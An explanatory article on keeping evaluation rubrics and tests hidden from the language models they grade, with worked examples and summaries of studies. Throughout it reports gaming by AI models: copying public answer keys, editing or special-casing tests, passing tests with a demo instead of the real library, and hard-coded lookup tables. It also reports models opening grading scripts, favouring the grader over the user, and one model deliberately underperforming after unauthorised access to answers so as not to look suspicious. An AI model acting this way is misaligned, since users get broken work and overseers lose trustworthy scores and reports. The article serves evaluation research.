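# Keeping evaluation criteria hidden from the models they are used to grade

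## What is hidden, from whom, and what hiding is meant to protect

People mostly evaluate language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by setting tasks, called items, and scoring the responses. If an item has one correct answer, the evaluator can compare the response with a stored answer key. Medical advice and research plans have no single correct answer, so evaluators write a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. A criterion is one requirement, such as "states the dose limit". The judge, which applies the criteria, may be a person, a program or another language model.

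Rubrics come from educational measurement, where examiners have long kept test content from test takers. Evaluators of language models often hide the rubric, answer key or test items too. They worry that a model, or the company building it, will otherwise prepare for that particular test, and that the score will then reflect skill at the test more than the ability it was meant to measure.

How a model could prepare for a checklist depends on how developers train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network huge amounts of text and other data, much of it from the internet. In post-training, they refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces responses, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely.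 Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In mathematics and coding, a program can compute the score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended the method to medicine and science by having a judge model score the policy's responses against a rubric. Rubrics are therefore now used both to test models and to train them, and this dual use causes much of the trouble with hiding them.

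### A rubric with three criteria

Suppose a user writes that they have had a headache for two days and asks how much paracetamol they can take. The evaluator's rubric has three criteria:

- names warning signs of something more serious (weight 1)
- states the dose limit (weight 2)
- says when to see a doctor (weight 2)

Real rubrics are longer. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a set of 65 research questions that has 931 yes/no criteria in total, about 14 per question, each weighted from 1 to 3.

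The criteria are in ordinary language, so no simple calculation can check them. A judge model receives the question, the response and the criterion, and returns 1 if it finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The score that Gunjal and colleagues compute is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is the judge's verdict on it, 0 or 1. (Rubrics that also list faults, with negative weights, need a slightly different formula. With only positive weights the variants agree.)

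An answer scores (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6 if it lists a stiff neck, confusion and sudden severe pain as warning signs, gives the usual adult limit of 4 grams in 24 hours, and never mentions a doctor. An answer that lists the same warning signs but recommends only rest and water scores 1/5 = 0.2.

The better answer can earn its last two points in at least two ways. The model can give this person sound advice, which is to see a doctor if the headache outlasts a few more days of treatment and to go to hospital at once if any of the warning signs appears. Or it can end this answer, and every other answer, with "See a doctor if your symptoms persist or get worse." A judge looking for a statement about when to see a doctor will probably credit both, in which case both answers score 1.0.

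The difference shows up only in other cases, such as someone who took three times the limit yesterday and feels fine. Following the stock sentence, that person would wait, but they need to go to a hospital now, because serious liver damage can follow a day or more without alarming symptoms.

Rubrics in use give models many opportunities for reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the judge must check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the researchers note that boilerplate disclaimers can satisfy the safety criteria among them.

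### The parts an evaluator can withhold

"Hidden criteria" can refer to several different things, and knowing each of them is useful in a different way.

| Part | In the headache example | What knowing it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Items | The question about paracetamol | Rehearsing an answer to that exact question |
| Answer key or hidden tests | The stored figure, 4 grams in 24 hours | Copying the figure |
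| Criteria | Warning signs, dose limit, when to see a doctor | Covering these points and neglecting everything else |
| Weights | 1, 2 and 2 | Dropping the warning signs first when space is short |
| Judge's identity and instructions | Which model grades, and how literally it reads each criterion | Writing in whatever phrasing that judge tends to credit |
| Construct | Safe medical advice, as opposed to, say, clear writing | Working on the ability itself, and interpreting the score |

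In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. They define content as the questions, answer keys and scoring rules, and design as the construct being measured and the evidence that scores reflect it.

An evaluator can easily hide one part of an evaluation and expose another. Chatbot Arena lets users put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The questions change constantly, so no developer can memorise them. But the rule that turns votes into rankings is public and fixed. Truong and colleagues count it as exposed content because developers can tune a model to win votes.

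An evaluator can also hide only the weights given to each measure. Truong and colleagues cite a 2018 economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random, so the worker has to spread effort over all the measures. In the model, this can beat any fully transparent scheme, provided the worker is risk-averse and knows better than the employer which measures are easy to do well on.

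Knowing the judge's instructions can help a developer raise a model's score. In the grading prompt that Mahmoud and colleagues print, a criterion containing the words "such as" counts as met when the response gives just one of the listed examples. A developer who knew that could train a model to give only one example. The judge's identity is useful for similar reasons. On responses to 1,000 medical prompts, the small model GPT-4o-mini granted credit that a panel of stronger judges refused in 10.3% of its verdicts, compared with 4.8% for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who knows which of the two is grading knows roughly how vague a response can be and still get credit.

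### The parties an evaluator can withhold them from

In papers, "the model cannot see the rubric" usually means that the rubric is not in the model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. This is a fairly weak kind of secrecy, because the rubric may still be used in training and be available to the developer and the public.

In Mahmoud and colleagues' own training runs, the policy's prompt contains only the user's message. A judge computes the reward from the full rubric at every step, so every criterion influences the training even though none appears in the prompt.

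*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for training models to write research plans. It describes the rubric as "withheld at inference", meaning when the finished model is in use, but training uses the rubric twice. First, a copy of the model with the rubric in its context acts as a teacher. The student writes a plan from the question alone, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. Then the same rubric supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. The team built its own test sets from papers released after January 2026, so the particular criteria were new to the model, but the two dimensions of grading, methodological innovation and experimental design, were the ones it had trained on.

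A developer's staff may still see a test that is kept out of training when they choose between versions of a model and edit its instructions by hand. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, handles this by giving entrants public feedback while they work and using a separate hidden test set to decide the final ranking.

Test items are harder to keep hidden when the model is commercial. The evaluator has to send every item in full to the developer's servers, and Truong and colleagues point out that the developer may log it. After that, the item stays secret only if the developer chooses not to look. The rubric and answer key don't need to be sent, so they should be easier to protect than the items, at least when the evaluator grades on its own machines.

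Secrecy from the public matters because published text ends up in pre-training data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology often keeps its face-recognition test images private even after an evaluation is over. HealthBench, by contrast, is a public benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its prompts for evaluation and trained on about 3,500 of the others, in one variant using the physicians' rubrics as the reward. The model trained in that variant never had a HealthBench rubric in its prompt, but it would be odd to say that HealthBench's way of grading was hidden from it.

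### What the secrecy is for

An evaluator hides criteria so that the score can still be used to infer the construct, the ability or quality that the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts a model's capability, which has to be estimated from performance on tasks, with a person's height, which a tape measure gives directly.

Daniel Koretz, a Harvard researcher on testing, uses a vocabulary test as an illustration, retold in Education Week (2008). A typical high-school student knows about 11,000 root words, and a test might include 40 of them. Those 40 words matter only as a sample of the rest, and they work well as a sample as long as nobody has singled them out. A teacher who drills them for weeks can raise the score while the student's vocabulary barely grows.

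Validity is how well the inference holds up. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint handbook of three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a given use. Strictly speaking, then, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores rather than to the test. Scores on the same 40 words may support a conclusion about students who have never seen the list but none about students who have rehearsed it.

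Educational researchers use "score inflation" for scores that rise by more than the improvement in the construct warrants, and *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) uses the term this way. Machine-learning researchers use "reward hacking" for a policy raising its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to stand for. The ideas overlap heavily, but score inflation refers to the numbers, whatever produced them, and reward hacking refers to the behaviour that produces them. For example, including the stock sentence about seeing a doctor is reward hacking, and the two points it earns are score inflation.

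This suggests testing whether hiding has worked by checking if gains in the score carry over to a good independent measure of the construct. For the headache rubric, physicians could judge the answers without the rubric, or the model could be tested on new cases like the overdose, where the stock sentence is bad advice. Educational researchers call this an audit measure. If the score rises from 0.6 to 1.0 and the physicians see no improvement, the hiding has failed, even if the evaluator guarded the rubric carefully.

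Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a real failure of this kind. A system for identifying defects was given a revised prompt that used the judge's favoured vocabulary. The pass rate for its explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at identifying defects did not change.

What an independent check can detect depends on what it is independent of. Mahmoud and colleagues re-graded their policy's responses with a panel of three stronger models from different companies. The panel used the same rubric, so it could detect a lenient judge but not anything the rubric had left out. To find such omissions, the team also asked judges to compare responses without a rubric. Wahi cautions that subtracting one score from another means little unless the two share a scale, so often the most anyone can check is whether both went up.

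Gains can also carry over when the criteria are visible, if the model responds to them by getting better at the task. Showing that secrecy made the difference therefore requires comparing hidden criteria with visible ones. The test also depends on someone having defined the construct, and hiding the rubric does not fix a contested or unclear definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that many relied on such definitions.

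### Five ways for criteria to leak

Criterion leakage, in the broad sense, is any way a model's behaviour comes to reflect criteria it was not shown. Wang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for criteria that a reader could infer from the question alone. Leakage in the broad sense has five main routes.

- A model can guess criteria from the task: Wang and colleagues estimate that the question alone gives away 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in existing research-planning datasets, and 3.7% in their own.
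- Training rewards can teach criteria that never appear in any prompt, because responses that happen to satisfy them score higher and become more common.
- Returned scores let a developer learn about a hidden test by trial and error, and Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest.
- Test content can reach a model through its training data, which researchers call contamination, or through a web search while it answers, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) counts a leaked question separately from a leaked reference answer because a model can reproduce one without the other.
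- Test writers repeat themselves, so practice on old items pays off on new ones, and Koretz and Béguin regard this predictable recurrence as the core problem behind score inflation in schools.

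## What happens when the same criteria are shown and when they are hidden

Most direct comparisons of hidden and visible criteria come from programming, where the criteria are tests. Each test is a small program that runs part of the model's code on a chosen input and checks the result, so a suite of 200 tests works like a rubric with 200 criteria that is applied the same way every time. Researchers can show the suite to the model or hide it while keeping everything else the same. The models in these experiments mostly work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and revise their work over many steps without a person's help.

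Some experiments give the same model the same task twice, once with the tests visible and once with them hidden. Others show the model one set of tests, hide another, and score a single finished program on both. The two approaches can suggest quite different effects of making criteria visible.

### How much visible tests help

Ding, Long and colleagues (2025), in *NL2Repo-Bench*, had agents write 104 Python libraries from scratch, each from a long written description. They graded each library with the test suite of the open-source project it was meant to reproduce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 40.2% of the tests on average when it had only the description, and 59.4% when it could also read the tests. The number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. The average pass rate rose by more than 20 percentage points on small and medium-sized projects and by about 10 on the largest.

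The model was graded on the same tests it had read, so these 19 points could reflect anything from better libraries to code that handles only the tested inputs. Some of the gain is probably legitimate. One common failure when the model could not see the tests was code whose function signatures did not match the ones the tests used. A working library can fail for that reason, and a model that reads the tests can fix the mismatch immediately.

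Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, avoided this problem by grading on tests that the models never saw. They gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models 31 small Python tasks in which the code has to work and resist attack. They divided the tests into visible and hidden sets by type of behaviour, so a hidden test might use a different encoding or form of attack from the visible ones. Showing the models the visible tests before they wrote any code raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests by 19.3 percentage points on average.

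The average covers nine combinations of model and benchmark, and the results varied widely among them. Success rates rose in seven, in one case from 22.2% to 73.3%, and fell in two, in one case from 89.1% to 81.8%. With only 31 tasks, none of the study's comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Visible tests probably helped these models overall, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

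Passing the visible tests was weaker evidence of a good program when the models had seen those tests. When the models had not seen them, 213 of 465 programs passed all of them, and 12 of the 213 (5.6%) failed a hidden test. When the models had seen them, 389 programs passed, and 73 of those (18.8%) failed a hidden test. The share passing the visible tests rose by about 38 points, while the share passing the hidden tests rose by about 19, roughly half as much. The two averages weight the benchmarks slightly differently.

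The other half is not necessarily cheating. Some of the extra passes presumably come from harder tasks, where a program is more likely to have another fault. Liang and colleagues also suggest that test code can make a model focus more on particular values and less on the written requirements.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) offers some evidence about what useful information tests contain. Cuadron and Gupta turned the histories of real software projects into sequences of change requests, and used hidden tests to decide whether an agent had completed each one. In one experiment, they varied only whether the tests for requests already completed were visible in the project. The tests for the new behaviour stayed hidden in both conditions.

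Seeing the old tests raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, the two models for which both conditions ran cleanly. Cuadron and Gupta give two reasons. An agent could run the old tests to check whether it had broken old behaviour, which also counts towards the grade. The old tests also contained names, function signatures and conventions that the new hidden tests relied on. Cuadron and Gupta call this "interface leakage", but anyone joining a software project would expect to know its conventions. If a hidden test calls `parse_date` and nobody has told the model that name, a working function called `read_date` will fail.

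### When the agent can open the answer key

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied a much less legitimate use of visible criteria in *Chasing the Public Score*. In their pilot, an agent had to write a program that answers a yes/no question about people in census data. It had 600 training examples and 200 public evaluation examples, whose correct answers were in a file it could open. The researchers kept another 200 examples private. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a better one. Such repeated feedback can itself leak information about a test.

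GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public examples but averaged about 81% on the private ones. The researchers had selected and divided the examples at random, so the private ones should have been about as hard as the public ones and followed the same rules. The 19-point gap therefore comes from using the public answers, which manual inspection of the code confirmed.

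The full benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks involving tables, text and images. Chen and colleagues ran each of 13 agents three times on every task, for a total of 1,326 runs of up to 30 rounds each. A judge model read the agents' work and marked 403 runs as exploitative, including at least one on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462.) In nearly all the exploitative rounds, the agent copied the public answers into its predictions or trained on them. Four people checked a sample of rounds, and the judge agreed with the majority 92.1% of the time. Most of its errors were missed cases, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

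Stronger agents exploited more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by private score and by how often they exploited, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty, where 1 means the same order. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B in none. The 13 agents came from four model families, so some of this pattern may reflect how particular companies train their models rather than capability.

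The prompt's wording strongly affected how often runs were exploitative. On three tasks with four agents, all 12 runs were exploitative under the default prompt. Adding a sentence that described the public answers as part of a held-out test split reduced this to 9 runs, and explicitly banning their use for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction reduced it to 1. Twelve runs per prompt is a small sample, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

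The answers remained readable in all three conditions, so for these agents a plain instruction achieved most of what hiding the file would have. An instruction is still a weaker safeguard, because it works only when the model follows it. In one run under the milder wording, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them into its submission. Its public score was 1.00 and its private score was 0.01.

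To measure exploitation, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the agents to put the instructions first. The instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. An agent can pass only by violating the instructions, perhaps by editing the test or treating 7 as a special case, so a pass leaves little room for explanations other than exploitation.

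GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one impossible version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and 54% in another. Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to nearly zero, because an agent has no reason to write incorrect code to satisfy a test it doesn't know about. But hiding them also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write special cases to pass them.

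These percentages don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. The agents had no legitimate way to pass, and they had up to ten attempts with feedback on the failed tests. An agent that can solve the task properly has less reason to cheat.

### Full marks for the wrong product

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents the same task with and without access to the tests, and also examined the product separately. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library that other developers could add to their own web applications. An existing table, written for a different web framework, served as the specification and left little doubt about the required behaviour.

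A suite of 222 tests graded the result. In six runs, the agent had no access to the suite. In the other twelve, it could run the suite and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Nine of the 18 runs used Claude Opus 4.7 and nine used GPT-5.5. Without the suite, agents passed between 148 and 189 tests. With it, they passed 221 or 222 in every run except one, in which the agent never ran the suite and passed 161.

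The tests can check a table only when an application displays it, so they ran on a demonstration page that used the library. In the runs without access, the agents built no such page, so the researchers supplied one. An agent with access could pass by writing the behaviour directly into the demonstration instead of the library. Ma and colleagues inspected the code for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, at least one of these four functions worked only in the demonstration, and the library's version was missing or unused.

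They confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries and rerunning the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single-file demonstration of 1,758 lines instead of a library, and scored 221.

None of the six runs without access had this fault, but their libraries were unfinished, with 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours missing. In four of its six runs with access, Claude Opus 4.7 passed all 222 tests with a library that supplied all four functions. The visible tests seem to have led to a more complete library in those runs, although the agent stopped writing its own tests and left out the file needed to publish the library. GPT-5.5 had the fault in five of its six runs with access. Three runs per agent and condition can't establish how common the fault is, but they show that showing agents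 the same tests can improve one agent's library and ruin another's, and that the two may get almost identical test scores.

### What a gap between visible and hidden scores contains

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried to reduce all this to one number. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000, and they tested eight models on it. Agents can run visible tests that each check a single feature. Hidden tests then combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query. For a finished program $c$, the gap is

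$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{visible}}(c) - s_{\text{hidden}}(c),$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

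Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the "reward hacking gap" and treat any positive value as a sign that the agent has gamed the visible tests. Their own cases suggest that this inference is too strong, because at least three things can produce a gap.

SpecBench reports a rare, extreme case of exploitation. An agent was supposed to write a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions. Instead, it stored the correct outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

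Another is missing specification, where a hidden test requires something that neither the task description nor the visible tests mention, such as the unstated function name. Zhao and colleagues tried to rule this out by requiring the task descriptions to cover everything the hidden tests check, and each task has a reference solution that passes both the visible and hidden tests. But a reference solution shows only that the tests can be passed, and whoever wrote it may have known something the description leaves out. Such hidden requirements are also unfair to the model being graded.

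The third possible explanation is that the hidden tests are harder. Suppose that each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The program then passes 90% of the tests that check one feature, but only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of those that need four at once. This gives a gap of 24 points without any attempt to game the tests. Larger programs usually have more parts that must work together, so the gap could grow with size for this reason alone.

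A program can pass a smaller share of hidden tests than visible ones even when nobody has gamed the visible ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision, and the compiler's developers worked towards a separate public test suite and had never used SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost the whole gap came from hidden tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The suite its developers had used contained only valid programs.

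SpecBench and AgentPressureBench also seem to disagree about capability. Weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench, while stronger agents exploited more in AgentPressureBench. These findings can both be true because only AgentPressureBench's is about gaming. It counts agents that use the answers, which requires them to notice the opportunity and act on it. Most of SpecBench's gaps come from programs whose parts work separately but fail together, and better models write fewer of those.

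### Designs that separate the causes

Comparing programs written with and without the visible tests removes much of the ambiguity. Let $V$ and $H$ be a program's scores on the visible and hidden sets, and use the subscripts "shown" and "unshown" for programs written with and without access to the visible set. The quantity of interest is

$$(V_{\text{shown}} - H_{\text{shown}}) - (V_{\text{unshown}} - H_{\text{unshown}}).$$

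If the hidden tests are harder, or depend on something unstated, $H$ is lower for both programs, and most of the difference cancels. The remainder is the gain on the visible tests that did not carry over to the hidden ones. In Liang and colleagues' results, this is about 38 − 19 = 19 points. SpecBench has no such comparison because its agents always had the visible tests.

An evaluator can also write all the tests first and divide them at random. The two sets will be about equally hard and equally well specified, so even the simple gap between their scores is informative, as in the census pilot. Audit tests in education use matched sets for a similar purpose. But random halves also contain similar kinds of test, so a program that can handle only familiar kinds may pass both. Liang and colleagues divided their tests by behaviour to detect this, though sets divided that way may differ in difficulty.

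Visible tests may help by supplying requirements that the instructions leave out. To find out, researchers would need to give a model a complete written description of what the tests require, without the tests themselves. If the resulting programs did as well on the hidden tests as programs written with visible tests, the missing information would explain the benefit. None of these studies includes that comparison.

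SpecBench comes closest to this comparison, with an experiment that added combined-feature tests to the visible set and left the hidden set unchanged. For the database, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could handle combinations once it had tests for them. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed, perhaps because the combinations were hard to implement with or without tests. The hidden score alone would be more informative than the gap, because adding harder tests to the visible set can lower the visible score and shrink the gap even if the program is no better.

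These comparisons alone don't show that a model exploited the visible tests. A gain that doesn't carry over to the hidden tests might come from a lookup table or from an honest effort to fix the failures the visible tests reported. Researchers can tell these apart by reading the code, disabling the part that is supposed to solve the task, or including a few impossible tests.

### Rubrics written in prose

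A search found no experiment that puts a prose rubric in the model's prompt and then measures both the rubric score and an independent judgement of quality. *Building to the Test* comes closest, but it uses executable tests instead of a rubric and inspects the code instead of scoring its quality. Wahi's defect-finding system is also similar, but its prompt contained the judge's preferred words rather than the rubric.

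The programming results may not transfer well to written answers. To pass a test, code normally has to produce the right output for at least one input. A stock sentence can satisfy a prose criterion, as in the headache example, so visible prose criteria are probably easier to exploit than visible tests. They may also be more useful, because the rubric lists what a good answer should contain, which someone asking about paracetamol rarely does.

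Researchers could test this without much difficulty by putting a random half of each rubric's criteria in the prompt for one set of answers, leaving the rubric out for another set, and scoring both sets on all the criteria. Physicians who have not seen the rubric could then say which answers they would rather a patient received. If only the scores on the visible criteria rose and the physicians saw no improvement, showing the rubric would have inflated the scores. If the physicians preferred the answers written with the criteria in view, hiding the rubric would be withholding useful guidance from the model.

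## How a model can guess criteria it was never shown

A model can work out some of what is in a rubric it was never shown. If a person asks how much paracetamol they can take, for example, the model can infer that a good answer states the dose limit. Some models also reason about how a grader probably scores this kind of task, and then write what they expect to score well.

### Criteria that the question gives away

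Wang and colleagues built PaperGym, a collection of research-planning tasks, and estimated how much of a rubric a reader could infer from the question. They gave the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with all its criteria and asked, yes or no, whether each criterion could be directly inferred from the question alone. The leakage rate is the share of criteria that got a yes.

| Dataset | Content | Leakage rate |
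|---|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | Research plans (training set) | 3.7% |
| PaperGym-Innov | Research plans (test of methods) | 4.7% |
| PaperGym-Design | Research plans (test of experimental design) | 5.0% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | Science questions | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | Scholarly questions | 19.2% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ML | Research plans in machine learning | 31.3% |
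| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | Research plans from a range of papers | 34.1% |

Wang and colleagues attribute PaperGym's low rates to how they divided each paper. The question is based only on the paper's goal and background, and the reference answer only on its methods and experiments. In other datasets, the question and the criteria often come from the same content, so a criterion may restate part of the question.

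However, 3.7% seems too low as an estimate of how much a model could guess. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote PaperGym's criteria, some from the question and the reference answer and some from the question alone. The team merged the two lists, removed duplicates and kept the ten criteria ranked most important. A model can guess any criterion in the second list, since a model wrote it from the question alone. So either the ranking removed nearly all of these, or the judge returned yes only when the criterion was more or less stated in the question.

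One of the team's own experiments suggests that criteria written from the question alone are fairly important. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with different versions of the rubrics and tested it on PaperGym's two benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 10.8 on methods and 8.6 on experimental design. Training with the question-only criteria raised these scores to 13.2 and 10.2, training with the criteria that drew on the reference answer raised them to 12.3 and 9.3, and training with both raised them to 14.2 and 10.5. These results are consistent with much of the hidden rubric being predictable, although the question-only criteria may just have taught the model to write better plans in general.

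The judge also saw each criterion before deciding whether a reader could infer it. That may push the estimate the other way, since many things look obvious once pointed out. A more direct measure would be to have a model write its own rubric from each question and count how many of the hidden criteria that rubric includes.

### Fair guesses and free points

A high leakage rate isn't necessarily a fault. In the headache example, a model can easily guess that the rubric includes the dose limit, but it still has to know the limit to earn the points. A doctor would also guess that the rubric includes warning signs, which the question never mentions, because checking for them is part of treating headaches competently. Guesses like these use the ability the test is supposed to measure.

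Suppose a model must propose a way to detect fraud with very few labelled examples, and one criterion is "addresses the shortage of labelled examples". A plan might earn that point by repeating the problem in its opening paragraph. Wang and colleagues worry about this, pointing out that a model can raise its reward by paraphrasing the question. But their leakage rate counts the dose limit and the fraud criterion alike, so HealthBench's rate of 11.9% could mean that a model can earn points by restating the question, or that some criteria cover things any doctor would expect.

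A very low leakage rate can be a bad sign too. Most research questions have many good answers, and criteria that follow one paper's solution may penalise a sound plan that takes a different approach. GPT-5.1 scored 37 and 34 out of 100 on PaperGym's two benchmarks, compared with 62 to 77 on the three other benchmarks in the same study. Part of that gap is presumably because the tasks are harder, but part may be because the criteria require details the model had no way to know, like programming tests that call a function by a name the model was never given.

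A model that can't tell which points the rubric contains can also make a lot of points. If every criterion has a positive weight, an extra paragraph might raise the score and rarely lowers it. Wang and colleagues saw this in their own model, even with PaperGym's low leakage rate. After its final stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote longer plans that matched more criteria, which they describe as reward hacking. Judge models preferred its plans to the untrained model's for novel insight 80.0% of the time, up from 63.2% before that stage, but its win rate for scientific soundness fell from 72.0% to 62.1%.

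### Reasoning about the grader

Models can pad and paraphrase without any idea of who is grading them, but some models do seem to have one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

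This is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that notices it could hard-code the answers to some tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the task properly. That model is reward-seeking, but it hasn't hacked anything and it deserves its score. But its good behaviour may depend on its guess about the grader. Scores can't reveal this while the grader rewards the intended behaviour, because a model that aims at the score and a model that aims at the task will give the same answers.

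Some models write about their graders in their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before answering. In one hand-picked example, a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model followed the grader instead of the user. In tests designed to elicit this behaviour, two training versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In up to a third of samples, they looked for the grading script or opened it instead of guessing the criteria.

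Anthropic describes similar behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models' abilities and risks. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 guessed what a hypothetical grader might check and tailored their output to those guesses. Even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled.

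Anthropic intervened to weaken Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that the model had been using that representation to earn reward, though altering a model's internals can lower its reward for other reasons.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was acting on a criterion it had presumably made up itself.

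Models can also guess wrong. Højmark and colleagues say that models sometimes misjudge whether a grader is present or what it rewards, citing an analysis of current models' reasoning by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, published on OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026. Højmark and colleagues give no error rate, though the rate matters a lot for hidden criteria. A model that writes for the wrong rubric may neither help the user nor meet the real criteria, and its score will then understate what it can do.

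### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's belief and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly. Stating the new belief in the prompt might not have worked, because a model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise the setup as a test. When a prompt gave the grader a preference that conflicted with the user's, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted code in the user's style.

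Their alternative, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, is a four-step procedure that instils the belief through extra training. They mostly used harmless points of programming style, such as whether Python code puts text in single or double quotation marks, which work equally well.

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes.
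2. A language model expands each of the two preferences into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents cover only what graders and users prefer, and never how AI models respond, so the model under study has no behaviour to imitate.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
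4. Both copies write code for the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses single quotes.

Let $R$ be the share of programs with single quotes, $G$ the grader's preference and $U$ the users'. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(G_{\text{single}}, U_{\text{double}}) - R(G_{\text{double}}, U_{\text{single}})$$

The gap is positive if the model favors the grader over users, and negative if it favors users. A model that already uses single quotes in 98% of its programs has little room to increase that share, so for the style tests the researchers convert each share $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting.

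The team gave users the opposite preference because a model that learns only that graders like single quotes might infer that users like them too, and adopt them to be helpful. Something like this happened in early trials. The team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents about an EU law that required a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

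To check the method, the team trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the version trained to please users leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think that version's training had not fully worked, which is plausible because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before this training.

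### What happened to o3 during training

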